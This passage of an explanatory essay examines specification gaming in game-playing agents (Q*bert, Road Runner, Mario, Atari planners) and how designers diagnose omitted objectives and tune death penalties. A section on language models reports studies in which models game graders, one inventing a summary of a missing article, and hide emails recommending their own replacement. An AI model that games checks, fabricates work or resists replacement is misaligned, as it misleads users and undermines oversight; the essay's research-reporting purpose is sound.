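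It's also debatable whether anyone wanted the agent to keep its lives. Saunders and colleagues remark that Atari researchers don't care if their agents die millions of times while learning a game. They defined death on Level 1 as a catastrophe to test whether a human overseer could prevent one. For most other researchers, the problem would be that the agent never reached Level 2.

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and finishes a level by changing the colour of every cube. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained an agent that collected some points and then stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy were enough to earn an extra one, and it could repeat this.

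A score that counted remaining lives would do little to discourage this, because the agent ends each cycle with as many lives as it had at the start. A designer who wanted to discourage the deaths would have to make the score count each one. The agent gave up progress through the levels rather than lives.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues used an evolution strategy. In each round, they had 798 slightly altered versions of a neural network each play a game, then moved the network's settings towards those of the 50 best versions, with more weight on the highest scorers. The method compares total points from whole games and doesn't discount points scored later, so a short lookahead can't explain the deaths. They let games last up to 25,000 steps and didn't end them at the first death, so that the agent could learn strategies that span several lives.

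A search agent would find the trick very differently. The evolution strategy keeps altered networks that happen to jump at the right moment because their games end with more points, without ever predicting that the jump will kill the enemy. A search agent could try the jump in simulation, where the points for the enemy would appear within a few seconds. It could therefore start sacrificing lives in its first game, even with a lookahead too short to include the extra life.

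Another solution scored higher than the cycle. After the first level, an agent triggered a bug that brought it close to a million points, although it managed this in only 8 of 30 test games. This solution exploited a loophole in the game and has less to do with lives.

Some deaths in the same experiments gained the agents nothing and had a more ordinary cause. In Seaquest, where the player's submarine must surface for air, most agents dived to the bottom, shot left and right, and soon ran out of oxygen. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe this as an easy local optimum that training has trouble leaving. The score alone gave agents a reason to surface, since a submarine with air can keep shooting and earning points.

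If a stronger player with the same score would stop the behaviour, the omission isn't the whole explanation. The programs compare as follows:

| Program | What the score counted | What it left out | What the program gave up | Would stronger play under the same score stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Chance of winning | Margin | Points in won games | No |
| Leela Chess Zero, before the moves-left term | Expected result | Length of the game | Time and pieces in won games | Partly |
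| CoastRunners agent | Targets hit | Finishing | The race | Probably not |
| Road Runner agent | Points | Lives and progress | Lives on Level 1 | Probably |
| Q\*bert agent | Points | Completing levels | Progress, and lives that it earned back | Unclear |

The answer for Q\*bert depends on whether finishing levels earns points faster than the cycle does. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't make that comparison. Their agents often got stuck in local optima, so a stronger agent might have either abandoned the cycle or got better at it.

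### When only time counts

Human players sometimes die on purpose too. Speedrunners compete to finish a game as fast as possible, and in some games dying is a quick way back to a checkpoint. The search agents died for the same reason, because respawning was faster than walking. But speedrunners aren't gaming the specification, because the rules of their competition count only time.

In a hypothetical game, the player must fetch an item from each of three caves. After picking up an item, the player can walk back out or die and reappear at the entrance. Dying saves 34 seconds in the first cave, 20 in the second and 10 in the third. A player with three lives needs one to finish, so the fastest plan is to die in the first two caves and walk out of the third, which saves 54 seconds. A fourth life would be worth 10 seconds, because the player could also die in the third cave.

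The runner still takes lives into account, because running out of them ends the attempt. A cautious runner might keep one in reserve and accept a slower time. A life matters only for the time it can save or protect, and a runner who knows the whole route can plan for this from the start. These deaths don't result from a short lookahead or a weak search, and they don't need to be corrected.

From the button presses alone, the runner's deaths could look just like those of an agent that wastes lives. Runners who cared about survival could start a separate competition in which a death disqualifies the attempt. The best route would then change, even though the game and the players' skill stayed the same.

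### Language models

Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, can also follow a score at the expense of what the user wants. Bondarenko and others (2025) and Malmqvist (2025) found this in simple versions of chess and tic-tac-toe, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026). That paper's own eight settings include no video games.

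Two of the settings closely resemble a game whose score omits an objective. In one, the model must complete a set of written tasks, but the file for one task is empty. The model has information that the grader checks only whether every task has an answer in the right format. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues show an example in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 invents a summary of a missing article. In the other setting, the model records sales and can reach its quota only by including an invalid one. The quota is based on the total, regardless of whether the sales are genuine.

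Every leading model the researchers tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models did so least. Two of the settings measure a difference between two conditions. In one, the researchers take how often a model hides an email recommending its own replacement and subtract how often it hides one recommending the replacement of a different assistant. They count any negative difference as zero, so a model with no real preference could score slightly above zero by chance.

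They also compared four pairs of models, where the second model in each pair was the first after further training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. This training raised the rate of specification gaming in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was about 300% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. The models may have learned the habit during training, much of which involved mathematics and code with automatic checks. But the earlier models also struggled to make progress in some harder settings, so, like a weak search, they sometimes never reached an opportunity to cheat.

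All six models with adjustable reasoning gamed the specification more often at the high reasoning setting than at the low one, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. However, more reasoning reduced every model's rate on at least one task, and the two Claude models did as badly or worse with no reasoning. Most of the tested models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer ones.

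Longer reasoning differs from longer lookahead. A search agent that looks further ahead applies the same scoring function to more of the game, so the result depends only on what happens in that part of the game. A language model that reasons for longer may find a way to satisfy the grader or reconsider what the user wanted.

A search agent playing Mario also has no information about the designer's wishes beyond its score, so playfun could not learn that Murphy cared about Mario's lives. A language model has usually received the request in plain words, and its training included a great deal of writing about what people expect. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented the summary, the grader did not check whether the article existed, but the model had seen that the file was empty.

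## How can a designer tell that an omitted objective is the cause?

An agent can neglect an objective that its score leaves out and still score well, so a designer can't detect the problem from the score. In an experiment with the strategy game StarCraft II, researchers saw the rewards rise and thought their agents were learning to win small battles. When they watched the play, they found that the agents were running outside the area where they controlled their troops, and the game's built-in program was taking over and fighting quite competently. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, described this to Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) for *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning.

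A designer needs some information besides the score to notice a fault like this. Finding the cause usually takes an experiment as well, because a needless death can come from an omitted objective, a short lookahead or a weak search.

### Replays, logs and human play

Watching replays can reveal faults nobody thought to look for. Dharna and colleagues quote a developer named Whidden, who trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching new screens. The agent got outdoors but then stayed in one part of the first town. Whidden saw that the animated water, flowers and walking people there kept producing new screens. When Whidden required screens to differ more to count as new, the agent explored the rest of the map. This change also tested the explanation, which watching alone could not do.

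Replays can also mislead. In another case from the collection, people judged from video whether a robot hand was holding an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera. A designer can get more reliable evidence by logging the lives, health and clock at every frame, separately from the score. Such a log might show that Mario lost a life at frame 2,310 and gained 40 points in the next five seconds.

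An independent measurement of this kind exposed a fault in an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used simulated evolution to design a circuit that would produce a steady wave. One circuit had a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was picking up radio waves from nearby computers, which were steady enough to score well over the two milliseconds that the score covered. A log's weakness is that it contains only what the designer thought to record.

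A designer learns more from comparing the lives and time that the agent and a human player have left at the same point in a level than from comparing their styles of play. In the human-like play track of the 2012 Mario AI Championship, about a hundred spectators watched pairs of videos and guessed which players were human. The best program convinced 26% of them. According to Togelius and colleagues, spectators took hesitation, such as standing still, as a sign of a human. Baumgarten's winning program from 2009 never hesitated and always jumped from the last pixel of a platform, but this was not a fault in a contest about distance. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped Lego block on the same spectrum as AlphaGo's Move 37, which surprised Go experts and helped win a game against Lee Sedol. They know of no objective way to separate bad surprises from good ones.

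### A measure hidden from the agent

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned this kind of separate record into an experimental method. Each of its small worlds, at most 10 by 10 cells, has two ways of scoring the agent. The agent receives the reward function but never sees the performance function, which measures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call any difficulty the agent has a robustness problem if the two functions are identical and a specification problem if they differ. In a specification problem, the agent can earn the highest possible reward while scoring badly on the performance function.

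In one world, the agent loses 1 point per step and gets 50 for reaching a goal. A box stands in the way, and the direct route pushes it into a corner, where the agent can't get it out again. The performance function subtracts another 10 points for this. Suppose the direct route takes 5 steps and a detour that leaves the box movable takes 7:

| Route | Reward | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, box stuck in the corner | 45 | 35 |
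| Detour, box still movable | 43 | 43 |

Another world is a simplified version of the game CoastRunners. The agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, while the performance function counts its net progress around the track. Stepping back and forth over one tile earns as much reward as going around the whole track.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning programs, and in both worlds the programs got high reward and low performance. The programs needed a good deal of tuning to maximise even the reward. The researchers also trained each program 20 times per world and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. This makes the diagnosis clearer, because a designer can learn little about whether an objective is wrong from an agent that fails at it.

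A designer can do the same with a console game by giving the agent points as its score and keeping a hidden measure of, say, points plus 200 for each remaining life. The hidden measure needs both parts because, if it counted only lives, Mario could do well on it for quite a while by never leaving the start. The designer also shouldn't tune the agent until the hidden measure looks good, because the measure would then no longer be an independent check.

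The two numbers together give a first indication of the cause. The CoastRunners agent earned more points than human players but didn't finish the race, which suggests that the score omits an objective. The Road Runner agent died to repeat an easy level and probably earned fewer points than a good player would, which suggests weak play. One reason to treat these cases differently, according to Leike and colleagues, is that an agent gets more reward by overcoming a robustness problem but has no incentive to correct a faulty reward.

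### What the Mario competitions measured

Contests could supply this kind of evidence with little extra work, because the organisers can score every run in several ways. Togelius and colleagues describe only one measure for the main track of the Mario AI Championship, which was distance. The learning track used the same scoring after 10,000 practice runs on one level. Their overview doesn't rank the entries again by time, damage or remaining lives, so we can't tell from it whether another measure would have changed the order. The human-likeness track used a different measure, but only on its own three entries.

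Distance also can't distinguish between programs that finish every level. Baumgarten's program cleared them all, and another that did the same but took twice as long and got hurt more often would have tied with it. Baumgarten told Business Insider that he won partly through "exploitation of the winning condition", which may mean that his program ignored everything except reaching the right-hand end of each level.

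In 2010, the organisers added dead ends to the levels, which forced Mario to turn back and choose another path. All the programs that used only search did worse, and none of the nine entries cleared every level. The winner combined search with rules that an evolutionary algorithm had produced in advance. Togelius and colleagues explain that A\* would find the right path with unlimited time, but there are too many paths to try in practice. The distance score already favoured the correct path, so the failure came from weak search rather than an omitted objective.

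*Learning of Behavior Trees for Autonomous Agents* used the same Mario software but included more in the score: distance, enemies killed, the number of times Mario gets hurt, and the time left at the end. A designer who saves only the combined score can't tell whether it improved because of fewer injuries or more speed, so it makes sense to store the four numbers separately too.

The fighting-game contest in *DareFightingICE Competition* (2022) has two leagues, which can reveal a trade-off between speed and safety. One league ranks programs by rounds won, with ties broken by remaining health. The other ranks them by their average time to beat two sample programs, counting 70 seconds if they can't win within 60. A program that takes heavy damage to finish quickly might win the second league and lose the first. If the same programs enter both, a difference in the rankings shows that speed and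 safety conflict, but not why a particular program took damage.

### Separating three causes of a death

An emulator lets the designer go back to a saved state a few seconds before a death and run the agent again. Playfun and similar programs make random choices, so one repetition isn't enough. The designer might run the agent 20 times from the same state, count the deaths, and then repeat this with one change at a time:

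| Change | If the deaths stop | If the deaths continue |
|---|---|---|
| Add remaining lives to the score | The old score undervalued a life within this lookahead | The search found no safe option, the simulation ended before the life counter fell, or the added value was too small |
| Lengthen the lookahead | The agent had been missing either the death or its later cost | The lookahead may still be too short, or dying may cost nothing that the score counts |
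| Give the search more candidates | The search had been missing a safe sequence with a higher score | The search may still be too weak, or dying may really score best |

The first change can't distinguish an omitted objective from a short lookahead by itself, because giving lives a value can make up for either. If the game is small enough, the designer can test this by restoring the old score and extending the lookahead to the end of the game. If the agent now keeps its lives, the points alone were enough reason to protect them. If it still gives them up and the search is good, the designer has to decide whether lives matter apart from points.

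A negative result from the second change is weak evidence, because the lookahead may still be too short, as it was at 104 seconds in the earlier coin example. Longer simulations can also weaken the search, because the same number of candidates has to cover far more possible sequences.

The deaths may even become more frequent with the third change. If they do, the stronger search is probably finding more ways to gain points by dying, and the designer should suspect the score or the lookahead.

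A recording of a person playing can save much of this work. The designer replays the person's button presses from the saved state and scores the result with the agent's scoring function and lookahead. If the person's safe route scores higher than the agent's fatal one, the score was adequate there and the search failed to find the route. If it scores lower, searching more candidates of the same kind won't help. The designer can then let the same player continue from both outcomes. If the safe route overtakes the other later, that would suggest the lookahead is too short.

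All three changes may fail if the program has a bug. Baumgarten said that in his well-known video Mario almost falls into a hole because the program still had bugs. Murphy's Mario got stuck on the coin ledge mainly because of an error in the weights.

### Testing the pit jump

Murphy reports no test like this for World 1-3, but his explanation suggests how one would turn out. Adding remaining lives to the score should keep Mario alive but stuck at the edge of the pit. Keeping the old score but simulating more futures should eventually get him across. Simulating longer futures should change little, since the existing ones apparently already showed him respawning.

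A designer who tried only one of the first two changes would probably conclude that it removed the only cause, so it's worth trying both and watching how Mario survives.

If Mario kept jumping after lives were added to the objectives, the omission could still be part of the cause, because playfun's optimistic score ignores results below zero. The tester should repeat that run with an ordinary sum in place of the optimistic score. It would also help to record which future made the jump look good and whether playfun still had that future one round later. If playfun had already discarded it, the death was an unintended result of the search.

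The experiment would be practical even at playfun's speed of about 1,000 frames an hour. If each run covers 300 frames, twenty runs take 6 hours with the original program and another 6 with lives added. Doubling the length of the futures roughly doubles the time, to 12 hours. Doubling their number quadruples it, to 24 hours, because playfun tries every future after every candidate step. The total is about 48 hours, while Murphy spent thousands of hours on the coin ledge.

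For Bubble Bobble, a tester could change only the life counter in a saved state, from three to one, and see whether Bub becomes careful. This would isolate the effect of having lives to spare, which Murphy's run did not do because the last life also came at a different point in the game. The test would not show whether the score or the lookahead was at fault.

### What the catalogues of cases establish

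Most published cases have not been tested this way. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 cases by April 2020, from older lists and other researchers' contributions. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of Krakovna's list, has 62 entries and links to a form where anyone can suggest more. Each entry has a short description and a source, and most name the person who suggested it.

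Three of the 62 entries are about playfun, but none of them covers the pit jump. In "Dying to Teleport", the program deliberately dies in Bubble Bobble to reach the respawn location. In another entry, it pauses Tetris indefinitely. The third comes from one of Murphy's later videos, in which playfun, about to lose a hockey game, forces a draw by using a bug to make an opposing player disappear.

The one-sentence descriptions are useful for finding cases, but they can't establish the cause. The word "deliberately" doesn't distinguish an omitted objective from a short lookahead. The Road Runner entry gives the agent's aim as avoiding a loss on Level 2 and doesn't mention the extra points from repeating Level 1. The sources also vary in quality. Many are research papers, but the one for a robot vacuum cleaner that drove backwards to avoid triggering its front bumpers is a tweet.

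Dharna and colleagues checked their material more closely. They present 26 anecdotes from the work of over 100 researchers. The scientists involved supplied 16 as new first-hand accounts, and the rest come from interviews, papers and other public sources, sometimes with further details from those involved. The team mostly left out staged tests of whether a system would misbehave, because they wanted surprises that came up during other research. Some of the 26 cases, including Move 37, are successes rather than failures.

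One classification divides the failures into flawed rewards and flawed environments, but the line between them is admittedly fuzzy. StarCraft agents that left the battlefield are classed as exploiting a flawed environment because the researchers repaired the game's boundary. If the researchers had subtracted reward instead, the same behaviour would have been classed as exploiting a flawed reward. The categories therefore partly reflect how researchers chose to fix a problem.

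Neither collection can show how often specification gaming happens, because people don't report most of the agents that behave as intended. The 62 entries could come from a thousand experiments or a million. People are also more likely to submit a funny or surprising case than a dull one, and a single project can contribute several entries, as Murphy's did. The gridworlds don't give a rate either, since Leike and colleagues built the faults into them on purpose.

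The collections show that the problem occurs with very different methods, including evolution, reinforcement learning and search, and that it occurred long before playfun. Krakovna's list includes virtual creatures from 1994 that were selected for speed and evolved to grow very tall and simply fall over. A few well-documented cases like this are enough to show that a sensible-looking score doesn't guarantee sensible play.

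Agents have repeatedly exploited sources of points that refill themselves. The CoastRunners agent kept hitting targets that reappeared. Other StarCraft agents earned reward for damaging enemies, so they let the enemies' shields recover and damaged them again. In a 2021 contest for programs playing the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters, although the aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom. The designer of a new score could therefore start by listing everything in the game that comes back, including the player's character.

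## What happens when dying is given a penalty?

The simplest way to make a search agent protect its lives is to subtract points whenever it loses one. Bandres and colleagues tried this on 58 Atari games, and the penalty usually raised their program's score under the games' own rules. But in some games the program scored far lower with the penalty, and their change to the score applied to more than deaths.

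### A search for new screens

Their program, Rollout IW(1), works from the picture on the screen instead of the console's memory. It divides the screen into 16 × 14 tiles and records which colours appear in each. It also records pairs of colours that appear a certain distance apart, either on the same screen or on two successive ones. This gives about 20.6 million possible features, and each screen has only a small share of them.

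From the current state, the program plays random actions in the emulator until it reaches a screen with nothing new, then returns to the starting state and tries again. A screen counts as new if it has a feature that no earlier attempt reached in so few actions. Suppose one attempt gets a white ball into the top left tile after 12 actions. A later attempt continues if it gets the ball there after 9 actions, but stops if it takes 15 and the screen shows nothing else new. When the time for the decision runs out, the program plays the first action of the sequence with the highest score.

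An older method, IW(1), uses the same features but explores breadth-first, so it doesn't search deeply in a short time. With half a second per decision, IW(1) did at least as well as a human player in 7 of the 49 games with a human score. Rollout IW(1) did so in 19, with the original scoring.

### The "risk-averse" score

Because losing a life carries so little penalty in games like Breakout and Space Invaders, Bandres and colleagues gave their planner a second scoring function, which they call risk-averse. It multiplies every negative reward by 50,000, counts a death as −500,000, and leaves positive rewards unchanged.

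The planner can't shoot enough aliens within its lookahead to make up for a death, so in practice the new score works almost like a lexicographic ordering. The planner first avoids deaths and lost points, and considers points gained only when choosing between sequences that are equal on those.

The change penalizes both lost points and death. Each lost point counts as −50,000, so losing 11 points is worse than dying. If a game can take away 100 points at once, the planner will choose to die instead.

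The planner also discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.995 per decision, according to *Is Policy Learning Overrated?* (Ayton and Asai, 2022). At four decisions a second, delaying an imminent death by 2.5 seconds reduces its penalty by about 24,000 points. So when every sequence it has found ends in death, the planner will usually delay the death rather than collect a few last points.

Bandres and colleagues think this scoring is fair for comparisons with humans but less fair for comparisons with learning programs. People know that dying is bad before they start playing, whereas a learning program has only the game's points to go by. Bandres and colleagues therefore report results with and without this scoring.

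### Scores with and without the penalty

The planner chose a new action every 15 frames and had either 0.5 or 32 seconds to do so. (Playing in real time would leave it 0.25 seconds.) Bandres and colleagues averaged five runs for each game and setting. The scores below are the games' own points, without the penalty:

| Game | 0.5 s, no penalty | 0.5 s, penalty | 32 s, no penalty | 32 s, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
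| Q\*bert | 3,375 | 15,970 | 8,390 | 26,875 |
| Road Runner | 2,360 | 31,140 | 37,080 | 44,020 |
| Breakout | 82 | 86 | 36 | 336 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,620 |
| Space Invaders | 2,628 | 1,149 | 1,980 | 2,533 |
| James Bond | 450 | 10,760 | 22,250 | 12,656 |
| Pitfall | −81 | −303 | −131 | −723 |

With half a second per decision, the number of games at human level or better rose from 19 to 22 out of 49. Five games newly reached that level: Alien, Demon Attack, Q\*bert, Road Runner and Tennis. Time Pilot and Space Invaders dropped below it, although Space Invaders was one of the two games Bandres and colleagues had used to explain why a penalty was needed. With 32 seconds per decision, the number of games with at least 75% of the human score rose from 34 to 39.

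The penalty had a clearer effect on the scores. With 32 seconds, the average score rose in 36 of the 58 games, fell in 21 and stayed the same in one. *Planning from Pixels in Atari with Learned Symbolic Representations* (Dittadi, Drachmann and Bolander, 2020) reprints the half-second results with the penalty for 55 games. Of these, 40 were higher than the scores without the penalty, 14 were lower and one was unchanged.

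Many of these differences are too small to mean anything. In Robotank, for example, the half-second average went from 31.0 to 31.2. Larger differences are also hard to interpret, because Bandres and colleagues don't report how much the five runs varied. In James Bond, the penalty seems to help a great deal with half a second and hurt a great deal with 32, but one or two lucky runs could produce a difference like that.

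They also tested a version that keeps a separate record of new features for each level of points reached, so that a familiar screen counts as new if the planner reaches it with a much higher score. This version reached human level in 25 games with half a second and in 37 with 32 seconds. It was always tested with the penalty, so the results don't show how well it would have done without one.

### Why can a penalty raise the score?

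The penalty isn't part of the game's score, but it makes up for points that the search can't take into account. In the earlier coin example, any penalty above 50 makes the character walk and finish the game with more points than before.

A penalty also helps when the search finds no points. Without it, a sequence that ends in death and one that ends on a safe but familiar screen both score 0, and the planner may choose either. This may be what happened in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and the plain planner scored nothing even with 32 seconds. The penalty can't lead the planner to points directly, but it keeps the character alive longer, so later searches have more chances to find some.

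The penalty works only if the death appears in the simulation. Rollout IW(1) stops an attempt at the first screen with nothing new, so it may stop just before the character hits the ground. The planner then treats that sequence of actions as safe.

Space Invaders shows a possible drawback of the penalty when the search is weak. In half a second, the planner can try only a few sequences of moves, and it may find several in which it shoots an alien and dies but none in which it shoots one and survives. The penalty would then make it retreat instead of taking the points. With 32 seconds, it has a better chance of finding a safe way to shoot, and the penalty raised the score. This explanation is a guess, because Bandres and colleagues don't describe how the planner played.

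### Did the change work because of deaths?

The risk-averse score changes the value of every lost point as well as every death, and Bandres and colleagues tested only the two changes together. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that protecting lives helped.

In six of the games, the player competes against an opponent and has no lives to lose: Boxing, Double Dunk, Fishing Derby, Ice Hockey, Pong and Tennis. The change can still affect these games because a point for the opponent is a negative reward. With 32 seconds, scores improved in Boxing and Tennis and got worse in the other four. Scores rose in 34 of the remaining 52 games, most of which have lives. Making the planner more averse to losing points doesn't seem to help much by itself, although six games are a small sample.

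Breakout shows the effect of penalizing deaths more clearly, because the player's score can't go down. Multiplying negative rewards therefore has no effect, and the rise from 36 to 336 must come from the penalty for deaths or from chance. Without the penalty, the planner did worse with 32 seconds than with half a second, which suggests that more simulation alone would not fix the problem.

The result in Pitfall is harder to explain. The player loses points for falling into holes and running into logs. The penalty for dying and the multiplied losses should both make the planner more careful, yet it lost over five times as many points with them as without. It may have survived longer and so had more time to lose points. Testing this would require running the planner with each change alone and recording how long each game lasted.

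### What later planners did

Dittadi and colleagues built the planner VAE-IW by replacing Rollout IW(1)'s 20.6 million features with 4,500 that a neural network had learned from 15,000 screens of each game. They tested it with and without risk aversion. The risk-averse version had a higher average score in 31 of 47 games, a lower one in 15 and the same in one.

They also gave the version without risk aversion 32 seconds instead of half a second. This makes it possible to compare a change of score with a stronger search. The table shows five games in which the penalty helped a lot and two in which it didn't:

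| Game | No penalty, 0.5 s | No penalty, 32 s | Penalty, 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 772 | 1,158 | 12,647 |
| Atlantis | 40,620 | 49,500 | 1,977,520 |
| Centipede | 22,020 | 166,245 | 428,452 |
| Demon Attack | 9,656 | 5,397 | 285,868 |
| Up'n Down | 35,964 | 91,592 | 762,453 |
| Freeway | 6.2 | 29.4 | 5.3 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 5,160 | 20,960 | 4,550 |

In the first five games, adding the penalty raised scores far more than multiplying the thinking time by 64. Dittadi and colleagues stopped each run after 15,000 actions, or just over an hour of play. With the penalty, at least one run reached this limit in Atlantis, Centipede, Demon Attack and Up'n Down, while no half-second run in these games reached it without the penalty. So the planner seems to have earned the extra points mainly by staying alive.

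The extra planning time probably didn't help much here because it didn't extend the lookahead. Dittadi and colleagues found that 32 seconds let the planner try many more action sequences, but these were no longer on average. They could still end before the later consequences of losing a life appeared. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, there are no lives to lose, so a penalty for dying doesn't help, but a stronger search does.

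These comparisons have some weaknesses. The risk-averse averages come from ten runs and the others from five. Dittadi and colleagues also describe risk aversion only as multiplying negative rewards and don't mention a separate penalty for dying. They probably used both, though, because they say they follow Bandres and colleagues, and multiplication alone couldn't have raised their Breakout score from 13.0 to 45.7.

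A penalty for dying that helps one planner may hurt another in the same game. In Road Runner, the half-second score of Bandres and colleagues' planner rose thirteenfold with the penalty, while VAE-IW's fell from 4,720 to 2,980. The two planners differ mainly in the features they use to decide which screens are new.

Ayton and Asai built on VAE-IW with a planner called Olive, which keeps learning new features as it plays. They used the risk-averse setting in all 55 games. Their experiments separate the effects of how they trained the network, how the search picked actions and how they collected new screens, but not the effect of the penalty. Olive averaged higher than Rollout IW(1) in 42 games and lower in 11, and both planners had the penalty. It did better than DQN, a learning program from DeepMind, in 31 games and worse in 17. Bandres and colleagues considered this kind of comparison less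 fair, because DQN had no such penalty.

Other researchers seem to have left the penalty out. In *Deep Policies for Width-Based Planning in Pixel Domains*, Junyent, Jonsson and Gómez (2019) trained a neural network to suggest actions to the search. They don't mention risk aversion, and they compare their planner's scores with the plain scores of Rollout IW(1).

O'Toole, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *Width-based Lookaheads with Learnt Base Policies and Heuristics Over the Atari-2600 Benchmark*, warn against comparing scores across these papers. Bandres and colleagues let the planner choose from all 18 joystick actions in every game, while Junyent and colleagues allowed only the actions that have an effect in each game, which leaves 4 in Breakout. Some researchers limited the planner's time, and others the number of simulated actions. O'Toole and colleagues ask for a common set of rules.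 Those rules should probably also cover whether the planner is penalized for deaths, given how much the penalty changed the results in Atlantis.

O'Toole and colleagues' own planner deals with part of the problem without a penalty. Earlier planners of this type gave no value to anything after the end of a simulated sequence. Theirs uses a neural network to estimate the points still to come, so a position likely to lead to an early end can score less. It beat two versions of Rollout IW(1) in 47 and 49 of 53 games, but it also learned which actions to try, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the estimate.

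### Treating a lost life as the end of the game

Reinforcement learning agents are often trained with life-loss termination. The experimenter treats the loss of one life as the end of the game, so no later reward counts towards the actions that led to the loss. DQN's designers used this method in training, then tested the program on whole games.

In a simple case, life-loss termination, which treats losing a life as the end of the game, doesn't change how much the agent loses by dying, though it can look like an enormous penalty. Suppose the agent has three lives worth 600 points each and has used up half of the current one. If it survives, it can expect 300 more points from this life and 1,200 from the other two. If it dies, it can expect only the 1,200, which is 300 less. With life-loss termination, surviving is worth 300 and dying is worth 0, so the difference is still 300.

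The signal matters because most learning agents discount later rewards. Suppose an agent makes 15 decisions a second with a discount factor of 0.99, earns 10 points a second, and has so many lives that the end of the game is too far away to matter. Its future rewards are worth about 71 points after discounting. If it dies and returns 3 seconds later, they are worth about 45, because it only has to wait 3 seconds to start earning again. Dying therefore lowers the value of its future rewards by 26 points, so the agent will die to get a bonus of 30. Under life-loss termination, the agent loses all 71 points by dying, so it will not die for that bonus.

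The agent can also learn sooner that dying is bad, because the reward stops immediately after the first death instead of after the last one.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* nevertheless recommends ending an episode only when the game is over. This is partly because the number of lives is game-specific information, and researchers want to test agents that need as little of it as possible. The paper also cites earlier work in which using this information made an agent play worse.

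An agent trained this way can't learn that a life is sometimes worth losing. The best Pac-Man players deliberately lose their spare lives on level 256, but life-loss termination would make each of those deaths look like the end of the game. It would also hide the benefit of the Q\*bert cycle, because the agent earns the extra life after it dies. A designer who only wants points should allow such strategies, but one who dislikes needless deaths may be glad to rule them out.

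Life-loss termination can also backfire when rewards are negative and the agent does best by ending the game. Losing all three lives may take a long time, but with life-loss termination the agent only has to lose one. A designer who uses this signal therefore has to make sure that staying alive normally earns a positive reward.

### How much should a death cost Mario?

In a platform game, a reward for distance can conflict with a penalty for dying. Kauten's formula for Super Mario Bros. gives one point per pixel of progress and subtracts 15 points for a death. A block in the game is 16 pixels wide, so the penalty is slightly smaller than the reward for advancing one block.

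Suppose Mario is standing at a pit, and a search with a short lookahead finds no way across. Its best attempt carries him 40 pixels before he falls. With a death penalty of 15, that scores 40 − 15 = 25, while standing still scores 0 or slightly less because of the clock. Mario therefore jumps into the pit even though the scoring function counts deaths. If the designer raises the penalty to 1,000, jumping scores −960 and Mario stays where he is.

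Neither penalty gets him across. The larger one only delays his death, because if he keeps waiting, he loses the life when the time runs out. That is too far ahead for the search to include. To make progress, the agent needs a better search that finds the jump.

Kauten built his package for learning agents, which may explain why such a small penalty is acceptable. In its single-level versions, Mario has only one life, so when he dies he also loses all the distance he could still have covered. A trained agent can learn to account for that loss, but a search that looks two seconds ahead can't. The package also limits each step's reward to between −15 and 15, so a designer who wants a larger penalty has to change the limit as well. In the Farama Foundation's variant, a death counts as −25 before the designer weights it.

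A planner like Baumgarten's, which searches for the fastest route, needs the penalty in seconds. If Mario saves half a second by running through an enemy but loses his power-up, the planner runs through it when the penalty for damage is below half a second and avoids it when the penalty is higher. Mario can survive a hit while he has a power-up, so a planner scored only on distance may waste power-ups in the same way that other agents waste lives.

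### When Mario stops moving

Whether a large penalty makes the agent too cautious depends on how the search combines its simulations. Many tree searches, including UCT, judge a move mainly by the average result of the sequences that start with it. Suppose crossing a pit is worth 100 points, standing still is worth 0, and a share p of the simulated jumps succeeds. With a death penalty of D, the average result of jumping is above 0 only if

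p > D / (D + 100)

| Death penalty | Share of simulated jumps that must succeed |
|---|---|
| 15 | 13% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% |
| 500,000 | 99.98% |

Random button presses often fail even an easy jump, so a search like this with a penalty of 1,000 may never leave the edge. This caution makes no sense once the program has found button presses that work, because the same presses will work again in a deterministic emulator. The failed simulations show only that random play is clumsy. Murphy's pessimistic version had a similar problem, with Mario hesitating at pits.

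Rollout IW(1) avoids this because it judges a move by the best sequence it has found. In the version by Junyent and colleagues, the value of each position in the search tree is

R = r + γ × (the highest R among the positions that follow)

where r is the reward for reaching the position and γ is the discount factor. If nine jumps end in death and one succeeds, the jump counts as a success, whatever the size of the penalty. This is probably why Bandres and colleagues could use a penalty as large as 500,000 without making the planner useless in most games. It becomes timid only when the search hasn't found any safe sequence.

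A designer can also combine the two rules by weighting the best result by m and the average by 1 − m. Suppose two of ten simulated jumps succeed, for 100 points each, and the other eight lose 100 points each. The average is −60 and the best result is 100, so Mario jumps if m is above 0.375. With a penalty of 1,000, the average drops to −780 and Mario jumps only if m is above about 0.89, so a larger penalty requires more weight on the best result.

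That is safe only while the game is deterministic. The Atari software also has a noisy mode, in which the same actions don't always have the same effect. Bandres and colleagues leave this mode to future work. In it, one successful simulation doesn't prove that a jump is safe, and the share of jumps that fail is some evidence of the real risk. Some hesitation at the edge is then reasonable, and the size of the penalty determines how much.

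## What corrections are there besides a penalty?

A death penalty subtracts points for each life lost. If the penalty is too small, the agent keeps wasting lives, and if it is too large, some agents hesitate at every pit. The designer can instead limit how many lives the agent may lose, or have it rank lives above points. Other remedies involve improving the search or trying to find out what the score should have included.

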